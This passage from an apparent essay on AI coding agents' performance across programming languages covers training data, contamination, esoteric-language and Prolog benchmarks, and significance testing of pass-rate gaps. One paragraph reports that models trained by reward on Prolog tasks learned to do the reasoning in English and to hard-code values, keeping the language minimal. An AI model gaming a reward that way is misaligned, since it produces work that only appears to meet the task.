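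All four models are old now, and the stronger ones already had smaller gaps. On the contest problems of Multi-LCB, GPT-OSS-120B did as well in Rust as in Python, although *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* chose Rust as an example of a language with less training data. The model was weak only in C# and Scala, and public collections hold far more C# than Rust, so old tools may explain the weakness better than scarce data. Multi-LCB's appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, released in 2016, and Mono, an older implementation of C#, although the main text names the newer .NET 8. Modern C# code could fail to compile in Mono. This is only a possibility, because the appendix also lists an old version of Java, and the model was not weak in Java.

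*An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises* (Barbero Jiménez, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini on Codewars puzzles in eight languages and found that it did better in more popular ones. The paper estimated that the language accounted for about 16% of the model's performance, the puzzle's difficulty for about 47% and leaked solutions for about 37%. Popularity is only one possible cause of the difference between languages.

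On tasks from real projects, agents do not consistently score higher in languages with more training data. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), agents judge whether a known security flaw in a software dependency can be exploited in a given project. Four configurations averaged 81.3% on Go and 71.3% on Python, measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The paper suggests the gap arises because Go's packages are easier to manage. *CodeTaste* (2026) measured how closely agents' restructuring of code matched what human developers had done. Scores showed no consistent trend by language, and Python scored lowest when the agents had detailed instructions. Neither benchmark uses the same tasks across languages, so these results can't rule out an effect of training data.

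Giagnorio and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids these problems. They further trained two Qwen base models on public code and documentation, about 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit, after removing files that overlapped with the test problems. The pass rate on the hard problems rose from about 1% or less to around 15%. It exceeded 25% when they also restored the models' ability to follow instructions by adding the difference between the weights of Qwen's instruction-tuned and base models. The languages and problems stayed the same, so the extra data must have caused most of the gain. This is strong evidence that more data helps with languages nearly absent from the training data, but it doesn't show that more Rust would help a model already trained on several gigabytes of it.

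### Training a separate model for each language

The ideal experiment would train a model on the same amount of each language and test whether the gaps disappear. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Scaling Laws for Code*. They trained 420 small models with the same architecture from scratch, each on a single language: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go or Rust. For each language they used ten model sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and six amounts of training text, from 2 to 64 billion tokens.

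The measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of code it has not seen. For each language, Yang and colleagues fitted the formula

L(N, D) = (N₀/N)^a + (D₀/D)^b + L∞

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and N₀, D₀, a and b are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

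The formula implies diminishing returns from more data. For a mixture of all seven languages, the fitted value of b was 0.69, so each tenfold increase in data cuts the second term to about a fifth. Going from 1 GB to 10 GB therefore helps much more than going from 100 GB to 1,000 GB. This fits the table above, where the steepest drop is between Racket and Gleam.

The languages also differed with equal amounts of data. C# had the lowest irreducible loss, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Python gained the most from extra data and larger models, while Rust levelled off early. On this evidence, a model needs less data for Rust than for Python to get close to the best it can do, so a twentyfold shortage of Rust data is a smaller disadvantage than it sounds.

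This order is nearly the reverse of the usual ranking by pass rate, in which Python comes first. One reason is that loss is an average per token, and much of a C# or Java program is type names and other required text that is easy to predict. Suppose a program takes 100 tokens in Python at a loss of 0.75 each, and 200 tokens in C# at 0.4 each. The total loss is 75 for Python and 80 for C#, so the C# program as a whole is slightly harder to predict, despite its lower loss per token.

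The training text may also have skewed the comparison. It contained the same algorithms in every language, so differences in subject matter don't affect the results, but each non-Python version was a counterpart to a Python one. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained these counterparts; at this scale a machine probably wrote most of them. Machine translations may be more uniform than the Python originals, and so more predictable, which alone could put Python last.

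Kotti and colleagues measured how well existing models predict 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects. Strongly typed languages were again more predictable. Java was among the easiest to predict, and Shell, a language for command-line scripts, was among the hardest. This is only a partial check because those models had been trained on unknown amounts of each language, a problem Yang and colleagues set out to avoid.

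Yang and colleagues also tested models trained on all seven languages together. The largest ordinary model in this test, with 7 billion parameters, solved 40% of the MultiPL-E problems in TypeScript, 37% in C#, 36% in JavaScript, 34% in Python and 15% in Java. Python was paired with every other language in the training text, so it was probably not scarce, yet it had no lead. We would expect this if Python's usual advantage comes from extra data and practice. With only about 160 problems per language, though, differences of a few points could be chance.

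The Java score may reflect how the training data was arranged. When each piece of code appeared next to its translation, Java rose from 15% to 32% and Python fell from 34% to 26%, with the same amount of text. Code in one language can also help with another. In a further experiment, six of the seven languages did better when half the training text came from a second language than when the model read the first language's text twice. Python usually did slightly worse.

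These results are only loosely relevant to current agents. Yang and colleagues note that leading code models have more than 100 billion parameters and train on several trillion tokens. Agents also practice extensively after training on code, and they can run a compiler and fix their mistakes. Practice and compiler feedback may erase a small difference between languages in next-token prediction, or more practice in popular languages may make it much larger. The experiment is good evidence that equal data does not produce equal loss across languages, but the size of the differences can't be used to estimate differences in pass rates on real tasks.

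### Equal amounts of what?

"The same amount of data" has no agreed meaning across languages. Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code*, trained models on between one and two billion tokens each of Java, C and Python, and warned readers not to compare the languages. They argued that no fair definition seems possible, because a token can carry more information in one language than in another. Python code, for example, has a larger proportion of names that programmers chose. Languages also differ in their standard libraries and in the problems people use them to solve.

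Two languages can have equal amounts of training data when counted in lines but not when counted in programs. The small Git programs in Endoh's experiment averaged 235 lines in Python and 517 in C, so a training set with a million lines of each would hold more than twice as many programs of this kind in Python.

Karampatsis and Sutton's results support their warning. Python code from new projects was slightly easier for their models to predict than C or Java code, but when the models could keep learning from each project, Python became clearly the hardest. Yang and colleagues avoid the objection about subject matter by using matching programs, but they still had to choose a unit, and they chose tokens. Researchers who adjust for "training volume" would also have to choose a unit, and they can only guess the volumes.

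### Problems the model has already seen

Contamination is different from the volume of training data. Training on a great deal of Rust teaches a model something general, but training on the solution to a test problem may teach it only that solution. Contamination can also vary by language, since someone may have posted a contest answer in Python and C++ but never in Scala.

Developers try to remove test problems from their training data, usually by searching for text. The StarCoder 2 team deleted code files that contained descriptions or solutions from HumanEval and MBPP. This misses solutions rewritten in another language without the original description. The team also did not run this search on its documentation or practice problems. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) looked for overlap between 83 benchmarks and StarCoder's training data, which was possible only because that data is public.

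For closed models, the main defence against contamination is to test on problems published after the model's training cutoff, the date its developer stopped collecting data. The model can't have read solutions to those problems. Ivanova and colleagues report that Multi-LCB scores fall in steps for problems published after a model's cutoff, and conclude that contamination inflates scores on older problems by an amount that varies by language.

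Their evidence supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The graph that shows the steps averages all 12 languages. Their appendix describes a similar decline in every language, from about 80% to 60% for the best models, and gives harder problems as another possible cause. Their scores allow a rough test of the second part. If a model had memorised mainly Python solutions, its Python score should fall most on new problems. The table compares scores on all 1,055 problems with scores on those from February to May 2025, after both models' listed cutoffs.

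| Language | Qwen3-32B: all | Qwen3-32B: new | Fall | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: all | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: new | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 77.5% | 57.6% | 19.9 | 85.6% | 74.0% | 11.6 |
| C++ | 70.2% | 55.3% | 14.9 | 86.6% | 75.8% | 10.8 |
| Java | 73.3% | 56.0% | 17.3 | 85.9% | 73.9% | 12.0 |
| Ruby | 68.4% | 52.1% | 16.3 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 15.6 |
| Rust | 51.4% | 40.1% | 11.3 | 58.8% | 47.7% | 11.1 |
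| Go | 51.3% | 42.1% | 9.2 | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 |

The smaller model's score falls most in Python, as expected if contamination is the cause. The larger model's score falls about as much in Python as in Rust, and most in Ruby, which is unlikely to have the most published solutions. Harder problems may also affect languages differently. If a model already fails many easy problems in a language because of syntax errors, its score has less room to fall. Contamination probably varies by language, but these scores don't establish that.

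New problems are still useful because they limit how much of a gap memorisation can explain. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between Python and Rust is 26 points on all the problems and 17.5 on the new ones, so most of the gap has a cause other than memorisation, at least for this model.

The method needs reliable cutoff dates, but Ivanova and colleagues list none for six models. For the GPT-OSS models they give 5 August 2025, which is later than the test problems. OpenAI released the models that day, so the true cutoff is probably earlier. Native tasks are harder to keep out of training data, since many public benchmarks use fixes that are several years old.

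### Whether to correct for training data

A team choosing a model for its existing code has no reason to correct benchmark scores for training volume, because it benefits from whatever the model has learned. The same applies to a team choosing a language for a new project. Python's large supply of public code helps that team even if Python is no easier for a model to learn. This advantage may not last, because the next model may have had more training in other languages.

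Contamination is still a problem for these teams. A model can reproduce the fix for a public Caddy bug from its training data, but that data won't contain the fix for a bug in the company's private server. Tasks that are newer than the model or have never been public are therefore better tests.

Training volume is a confound only for claims about the language itself, such as the claim that static types help agents. TypeScript and Python differ in their type systems, but also in how much code and how many practice problems each model has trained on. Adjusting for this in a regression would require the training volumes, which labs keep private, and a fair unit for measuring them, which may not exist. Repository counts are a poor substitute because they leave out the practice problems.

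To help separate the effect of training data from that of the language itself, researchers can train their own models on matching data, as Yang and colleagues did, though those models are much smaller than the ones people work with. They can also test current agents in languages so rare or so new that no model has been trained on much code in them, so the amounts of training data are all small and therefore more nearly equal. Running more agents on more tasks does not separate the two effects.

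## Testing agents in Prolog and other languages they have rarely seen

Esoteric languages are programming languages designed as jokes, puzzles or art. A Brainfuck program moves a pointer along a row of memory cells and changes the numbers stored there. Befunge-98 code is laid out on a grid, and execution can move left, right, up or down. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything out of functions, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play script. All five can express any computation that Python can, so a researcher can set the same exercise in each and know that a solution exists.

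Laboratories have little reason to train models on these languages, which makes them useful for testing how a model copes with a language it hardly knows. But their designers also made them awkward on purpose, so a low score can come from either the model's unfamiliarity with the language or the awkward design.

### GPT-5.4 with and without tools

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to counting the out-of-order pairs in a list. A program had to print exactly the right output on all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, models got the documentation and one attempt without tools, and none scored above 6.2% in any language. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When models could see the interpreter's output and revise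 up to five times, GPT-5.4 reached 11.2% in Befunge-98, the highest score in any esoteric language. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, or any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels in the other esoteric languages.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse in performance to scarce training data. They counted about 685,000 GitHub repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain the collapse, since models solve olympiad mathematics and do well in Rust. But olympiad results are weak evidence of how hard it is to add two numbers in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra also report that errors shift from faulty logic to invalid syntax as languages get rarer. Their own counts don't quite fit this, because nearly all Whitespace programs were invalid and most Befunge-98 programs were valid, even though Whitespace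 has more repositories (125 against 86). They acknowledge that settling the cause would require inventing a language and controlling how much of it a model sees in training.

Tools helped only a little at first. On the *EsoLang-Bench* website, the highest score in any language was 13.8%, by Codex in Brainfuck. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) then tested six agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, with a reference card for the language, a folder that kept its files, and unlimited test runs. It could submit up to three programs per problem to the hidden tests and learned only how many tests each one passed.

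| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
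| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems and none of the Whitespace problems when it had to answer in a single response. With tools, it solved 319 of the 320 problems in the four languages. Its training data was the same in both tests, so scarce data did not prevent it from solving problems in these languages.

The six agents' scores span 88.4 points in the esoteric languages and 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra conclude that ordinary benchmarks hide differences in ability, which is at least partly right. Kimi K2.5 beats GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku on SWE-bench Verified but comes last in the esoteric languages. The test format also widens the gaps, because problems in a session share one folder. An agent that writes a good helper library for problem four can reuse it in the next 76, while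 an agent that never manages to write one fails nearly all of them. The wide spread may mostly reflect that one ability. Chance doesn't explain it, since no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems over three sessions.

The harness probably doesn't explain the strongest agents' results. Opus and GPT-5.4 solved at most two fewer problems in Brainfuck or Befunge-98 when they moved to OpenCode, the harness Kimi used. Kimi was tested only in OpenCode, so the harness's effect on its results is unknown.

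### Writing Brainfuck, or writing Python that writes Brainfuck

According to the logs, Opus, one of the best agents, wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. Its handwritten program for the fourth problem, the sum of two integers, was 1,884 bytes long and failed. Even adding two numbers is laborious in Brainfuck, because the program reads "12" as the characters 1 and 2 and has to do the arithmetic digit by digit. Opus then wrote a Python program that tracked the pointer, named memory cells and printed the Brainfuck code. The generated code was 24,500 bytes long and passed. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra call this metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

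To find out how much it mattered, they banned it in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. They also tried making the agents write their generators in JavaScript or Rust. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 79 | 64 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 77 | 63 |
| Generator in Rust | 79 | 55 |
| No generator | 29 | 27 |

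The two agents are about equally good at Brainfuck when they have to write it directly. The 15-problem gap between them appears only when they can write a generator in another language instead. Opus also solves nine fewer problems when its generator has to be in Rust, so part of its Brainfuck score depends on how well it writes the generator's language.

The ban probably overstates the effect of generators, because the researchers enforced it by taking away the agents' shell, which also stopped agents from writing scripts to run many tests at once. But the ban may have covered too few languages. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra write that agents can produce Whitespace directly, but in their appendix they describe a generator as necessary, because text editors tend to corrupt the invisible code. Opus built an 84-line generator before its first Whitespace problem, so the perfect Whitespace scores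 may depend on generators as well.

The other two interventions were meant to help weaker agents. Some agents got written advice, drawn from Opus's session, to write a generator, build reusable parts, test locally, and fix the generator instead of its output. Others got the same advice and a small library of code from the strong agents' sessions. The library contained no solutions to the problems. The table again shows problems solved out of 80.

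| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone did almost nothing. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra infer that the mid-performing agents have the idea but can't build the machinery for it. This fits the Brainfuck results, since the library there contained working code for arithmetic and for printing numbers. It fits Befunge-98 less well, because that library held only a simulator for running Befunge programs, and the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini still went from solving 15 problems to solving 64, and the paper does not explain why. Perhaps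 testing is much easier when the agent can call a simulator from its own Python code.

Metaprogramming is still a legitimate approach. A company with its own configuration language may be happy with an agent that generates correct files by any method, but it would be less happy if its staff had to maintain 24,500 bytes of generated code by hand. Allowing generators raises GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck by 62 points.

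Success in esoteric languages may not carry over to rare languages that people use at work. Cosine's *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages* (2026) reports results on about 200 tasks in COBOL, Rust, ABAP (used in SAP's business software) and Verilog (used to design chips). Kimi K2.5, which came last in the esoteric languages, beat GPT-5.4 in COBOL, ABAP and Verilog but lost to it in Rust. No model passed half of the tasks overall. Cosine sells specialised coding agents, calls these results early signals, and used few tasks per language, but I still would not use a Brainfuck score to choose a model for COBOL.

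### What researchers have tested in Prolog

Prolog is also rare in public code, but its designers meant it for real work. The following program puts three talks into three time slots. Talk A has to come before talk B, and talk C can't be first.

```
slot(1).  slot(2).  slot(3).

schedule(A, B, C) :-
    slot(A), slot(B), slot(C),
    A \= B, A \= C, B \= C,
    A < B, C \= 1.
```

The first line holds three facts. In the rule below it, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\=` means "differs from". With the query `?- schedule(A, B, C).`, the user asks for values that satisfy the rule. Prolog searches for them without the programmer having to describe the search. It starts by putting all three talks in slot 1, which fails because A and B have to differ. It then returns to its most recent choice and tries the next value, a method called backtracking. The sixth combination works, with A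 in slot 1, B in 2 and C in 3. If the user asks for another answer, Prolog resumes the search and finds A in 1, B in 3 and C in 2.

Most research on language models and Prolog uses small models and mathematical word problems. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder by reinforcement learning. The model wrote a Prolog program, an interpreter ran it, and the model earned a reward if the answer was right. This method is attractive for a rare language because it needs no Prolog code written by people. The share of problems for which the 7-billion-parameter version wrote at least one correct program in four attempts rose from 64% to 88%.

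Before any of this training, one worked example in the prompt had already raised that model's score to 81%, whereas three examples made almost no difference in the esoteric languages. The model evidently knew a fair amount of Prolog and needed a reminder of how to use it. On 20 ordinary exercises, such as quicksort and binary search, training raised its score by 20 points, but only to a peak of 46%, so the ability to solve word problems in Prolog is far from general skill in the language.

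Even the word-problem scores can mislead because, as with the Python generators, a correct result can come from very little work in the language under test. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model in a similar way, and their most accurate set-up solved 90% of the problems. Models rewarded mainly for correct answers learned to reason in English and use Prolog only for the final sum. In one set-up, only about half of the programs contained at least one rule of their own and at least one arithmetic constraint. That share rose to 95% when the reward also counted structure, though accuracy generally fell. Pennino and colleagues also found programs with hard-coded values.

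Larger models write short Prolog programs reliably. Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *PrologMCP*, gave models a live Prolog session and 400 logic questions to translate into Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each got all 400 right, whereas GPT-4.1 got 76% when it answered directly. The programs were simple, however. "If X is kind then X is nice" becomes `nice(X) :- kind(X).`

The work closest to everyday use of a coding agent is by Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026), in *Case study*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 solve the first 33 of the Ninety-Nine Prolog Problems, a well-known set of exercises that in fact has 88. The first one asks for the last element of a list, and Claude wrote:

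```
my_last(X, [X]).
my_last(X, [_|L]) :- my_last(X, L).
```

X is the last element of a list if the list contains only X, or if X is the last element of the list without its first item. Claude also wrote 508 tests and proved 257 lemmas about its programs, such as that a search always ends. A separate proof checker verified the proofs. For the prime-factors exercise, the lemmas together prove that every whole number above zero has exactly one ordered list of prime factors.

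That result is impressive, but it isn't a pass rate. The researchers gave Claude hints and sometimes told it in plain language what to prove. Solutions to these exercises have also been online for many years. Mesnard and colleagues allowed only a small, pure part of Prolog without built-in arithmetic, so the number 2 is written `s(s(0))`. This often kept Claude from reusing published solutions, but it also makes the code unlike most Prolog that people write.

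None of these studies gives an agent an existing Prolog project and scores its changes with hidden tests. Prolog is not among the six languages that Epoch AI lists for Aider Polyglot, the four in Cosine's tests or the 17 in the chess-engine study. We therefore can't determine from the Prolog results how much worse coding agents perform in Prolog than in Python.

### No task is neutral between Prolog and Go

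Someone could build the missing comparison with Go as the other language. The talk-scheduling puzzle suits Prolog because the language has search built in. A Go programmer has to write the search, either as nested loops or, for a larger timetable, as a recursive function that tries a slot and undoes the choice if it fails.

A program that reads a large server log, adds up the bytes sent to each user and skips damaged lines is probably easier to write in Go than in Prolog. Go's standard library reads the file line by line, and a map holds the totals. In Prolog, a variable can't change once it has a value, so the program usually passes the updated totals from line to line. A parser for nested formulas might favour Prolog again, because Prolog has a good notation for grammars. Knowing that a task involves parsing therefore isn't enough to tell which language suits it.

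Here are some invented pass rates for one agent:

| Tasks | Prolog | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling puzzles | 80% | 60% |
| File parsers | 50% | 90% |
| Half of each | 65% | 75% |
| Four puzzles for every parser | 74% | 66% |

Go leads by ten points with an even mix and trails by eight with mostly puzzles. The languages tie if two thirds of the tasks are puzzles. In the earlier example with bug fixes and feature requests, using any one mix for both languages removed the false gap, but here the choice of mix decides which language scores higher. Adding a thousand tasks would only measure the gap more precisely for the mix the builder chose.

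A team can weight task types by their share of its own work. There are no such weights for a general claim that agents are better at Go than at Prolog, so it is better to report results for each task type separately.

### Scoring a Prolog program

Once the tasks are settled, the benchmark designer still has to define what counts as a right answer. The scheduling query has two correct answers, and Prolog would find them in the opposite order if the program listed its slots as 3, 2, 1. A test that expected the first answer to be 1, 2, 3 would then reject a correct program.

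Asking for all the answers creates another problem, because Prolog can give a correct answer and then search forever for more. This program finds which places are reachable from one another:

```
link(a, b).  link(b, c).

path(X, Y) :- link(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- path(X, Z), link(Z, Y).
```

The query `?- path(a, Y).` gives b, then c, and then never stops, because the last rule keeps calling itself. If the two rules swap places, the program loops before it gives any answer, although the logic is the same. Three ways of scoring therefore treat these programs differently:

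| Test | Scheduling program | Same program, slots listed 3, 2, 1 | Path program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer must match the reference | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| First answer must meet the conditions | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| All answers, in any order | Pass | Pass | Times out |

It is arguably fair for the path program to fail the last test, but some correct programs have infinitely many answers. For example, Claude's `my_last` can also run backwards, so the query `?- my_last(d, L).` matches every list that ends in d. A fair task has to state which arguments the caller will supply and whether the search must end.

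Recording why a program failed also helps. Pennino and colleagues stopped programs after five seconds and scored timeouts separately from wrong answers and syntax errors. Mensfelt and colleagues limited the search depth and told the model when it hit the limit, so the model could retry with a higher limit. Their tool also suggests similar names when the model looks up a rule that doesn't exist.

The same Prolog program can also behave differently depending on the system and its settings. In SWI-Prolog, the query `X = f(X)` succeeds by default but fails when a setting called the occurs check is on, as it was in all of Mesnard and colleagues' tests. Adding one line that tells SWI-Prolog to remember earlier results can make the path program stop, but not every Prolog system has this feature. A benchmark should therefore name the system, version and settings in the prompt and use the same ones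 for scoring.

Negation needs the same care. In Prolog, `\+ kind(X)` means the program can't prove that X is kind. In the logic questions used by Mensfelt and colleagues, "not kind" inside a rule meant only that the initial facts didn't list X as kind, even if another rule implied it. The researchers had to explain this in the prompt because an ordinary Prolog translation could have given a different answer from the one marked correct in the dataset.

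A benchmark could avoid most of these problems by having every program read input and print one answer, as in the contest problems. The scores would then be easier to compare with those for Go, but the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent can write rules that give several answers or run in more than one direction, which is much of the reason to use Prolog.

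## Telling a real difference in pass rate from chance

An agent that solves 60% of a benchmark's Go tasks and 50% of its C# tasks may be better at Go, or it may have been luckier on the Go tasks. Even with fair tests and tools, most benchmarks have too few tasks per language to tell which.

### Twelve C++ tasks and two C# tasks

Only 12 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual are in C++, so one extra solved task raises the C++ score by more than eight points. An agent that solves six of the 12 scores 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 75%. Its long-run pass rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

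Lolbench, by Peng and colleagues, has two C# tasks, and 20 of the 28 agents tested solved neither. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks would still fail both a quarter of the time. Testing 28 agents does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they all attempted the same two tasks. The paper also reports that agents do better in Python, C, C++ and Rust than in Java, Go and TypeScript. The average share of hidden tests passed across all 28 agents is 48.5% for C and C++ and 6.0% for Java, but the C and C++ figure comes from only seven tasks.

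Newer benchmarks can have just as few tasks per language. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) has 202 tasks across 13 languages, or about 16 each. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT 6.1 Sol on it by 81.5% to 78.4%, a gap of about six tasks in total, or an average of half a task per language.

### The smallest detectable gap

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks in each of two languages, and p is the average of its two pass rates. The gap between the languages is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds

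1.96 × √(2p(1−p)/N)

If two languages were equally hard for the agent, chance would produce a gap larger than 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/N) about 5% of the time, where p is the pass rate and N is the number of tasks in each language. The 2 accounts for chance variation in both scores. The 1.96 is there because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors (typical sizes of the chance error) of the mean. For p = 0.8 and N = 100, the threshold is 1.96 × √0.0032, or about 11 percentage points.

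| Tasks per language | Threshold at p = 50% | Threshold at p = 80% | Gap found four times in five, at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 points | 32 points | 46 points |
| 43 | 21 points | 17 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 11 points | 16 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 5 points | 7 points |

Calling the threshold the "smallest detectable gap" is misleading, because if the true gap is exactly 11 points, the measured gap will fall below 11 about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends planning for an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which means replacing 1.96 with 2.80. The last column uses this standard, by which 100 tasks per language are enough to find a gap of 16 points.

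### Python, Java, Rust and Elixir on LeetCode

An article on HackerNoon applies the formula to a comparison of languages. Five models tried to solve 100 LeetCode problems in each of four languages: Python, Java, Rust and Elixir. The problems dated from October 2025 to February 2026, recent enough that most of the models could not have seen them in training. LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected the programs. The models had no tools, so the scores measure code generation, not agent performance.

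| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 51% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 82% | 77% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 93% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 94% | 80% | 63% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 73% | 65% | 65% | 30% |

The author compared each language with Python and calculated significance thresholds of about 11.7 points for Java, 12.3 for Rust and 13.4 for Elixir. He concluded that no Java or Rust gap was significant and that every Elixir gap was, except Gemini 3 Flash's.

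The conclusion about Rust is wrong for GPT-5 mini, whose 13-point gap exceeds the article's own threshold. The thresholds are also imprecise for individual models, because each one uses the average pass rate of all five. Scores vary less by chance when they are close to 100%, so GPT-5 mini's rates of 93% and 80% give a threshold of 9.5 points. Calculated the same way, the threshold for Gemini 3 Flash in Java and Python is 8.8 points, so its nine-point lead in Java is just significant.

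For the other models, a gap that is not significant may still be real. Gemini 2.5 Flash did five points worse in Rust than in Python, with a 95% interval from 16 points worse to 6 points better. The model could be called about equally good in both languages only if the whole interval lay within a small margin chosen beforehand, such as five points either way. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) uses this kind of equivalence test.

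With more problems, the test could have detected smaller differences. The same author compared two database languages, MySQL and Oracle SQL, on 321 problems, which lowers the threshold to about six points. All five models did better in MySQL, by 10 to 19 points. The smallest gap, 9.7 points for GPT-5 mini, would have been below the threshold with 100 problems. Many of the database problems are years old, though, so contamination may have affected the scores.

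### Comparing results task by task

The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, which wastes information when both languages have the same tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 shared tasks in languages A and B:

| | Passes in B | Fails in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in A | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Fails in A | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The unpaired test uses only the totals, 80 and 70. The ten-point gap is below the 12-point threshold, so it is not significant. The p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference) is about 0.10.

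*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) explains that McNemar's test uses only the tasks that the agent passed in one language and failed in the other. The 80 tasks with the same result in both languages don't show which language is harder. If the languages were equally hard, each of the other 20 tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 in 20 tosses is about 0.04, so the same ten-point gap is now significant.

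Pairing helps because most tasks that are easy or hard in one language are also easy or hard in the other. If success in A were unrelated to success in B, the agent would pass about 24 tasks only in A and 14 only in B, and the p-value would be 0.14.

The LeetCode comparison should have used a paired test. The article gives only totals, but they bound the result for GPT-5 mini. The model failed seven problems in Python, so it solved at most seven in Rust but not in Python. The split between problems solved only in Python and those solved only in Rust is therefore between 13 to 0 and 20 to 7, which gives a p-value between 0.0002 and 0.02.

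On Lolbench, the same method gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 5's eight Python passes in Claude Code against two in OpenCode. OpenCode led in C and C++, but only by one task, which is too little to show a real reversal. It also passed more of the individual hidden tests in those languages, but those tests come from the same seven tasks, so they add little independent evidence.

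Native tasks allow a paired comparison between two models in one language, but not between two languages. A paired test needs results for each task, which leaderboards often omit. The Stanford lab's table of *Multi-SWE-bench* results includes them, but it has so many gaps that many pairs of agents have few tasks in common. Researchers also have to decide how to handle crashes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* keeps only the tasks on which every condition produced a valid result. In a comparison of languages, that rule could hide a real weakness if programs in one language crash the harness more often.

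### When the ranking of models changes with the language

Showing that the ranking of models depends on the language takes more data than showing a gap, because the calculation involves four scores. Suppose two models each score around 50% on 43 separate tasks in Go and on 43 separate tasks in Java, so that no two of the four scores share any tasks. The margin of error on the interaction is

1.96 × √(4 × 0.5 × 0.5/43) ≈ 0.30

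Model A would have to lead by 15 points in Go and trail by 15 in Java before the interaction reached the threshold.

Giving both models the same tasks within each language narrows the margin. If each model passes 50% of the tasks and their results are unrelated, they would disagree on about half of the tasks. If they disagree on only a quarter, the margin falls to about 21 points. Using the same tasks in both languages as well should narrow it further, since part of one model's lead on a task probably carries over between languages.

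Comparing significance labels instead of doing this calculation is a common mistake. On LeetCode, GPT-5 mini has a significant Rust gap of 13 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has a gap of 5 points that is not significant. This doesn't establish that GPT-5 mini's pass rate drops more with the switch to Rust, because the margin on the eight-point difference between the gaps is about 15 points without pairing.

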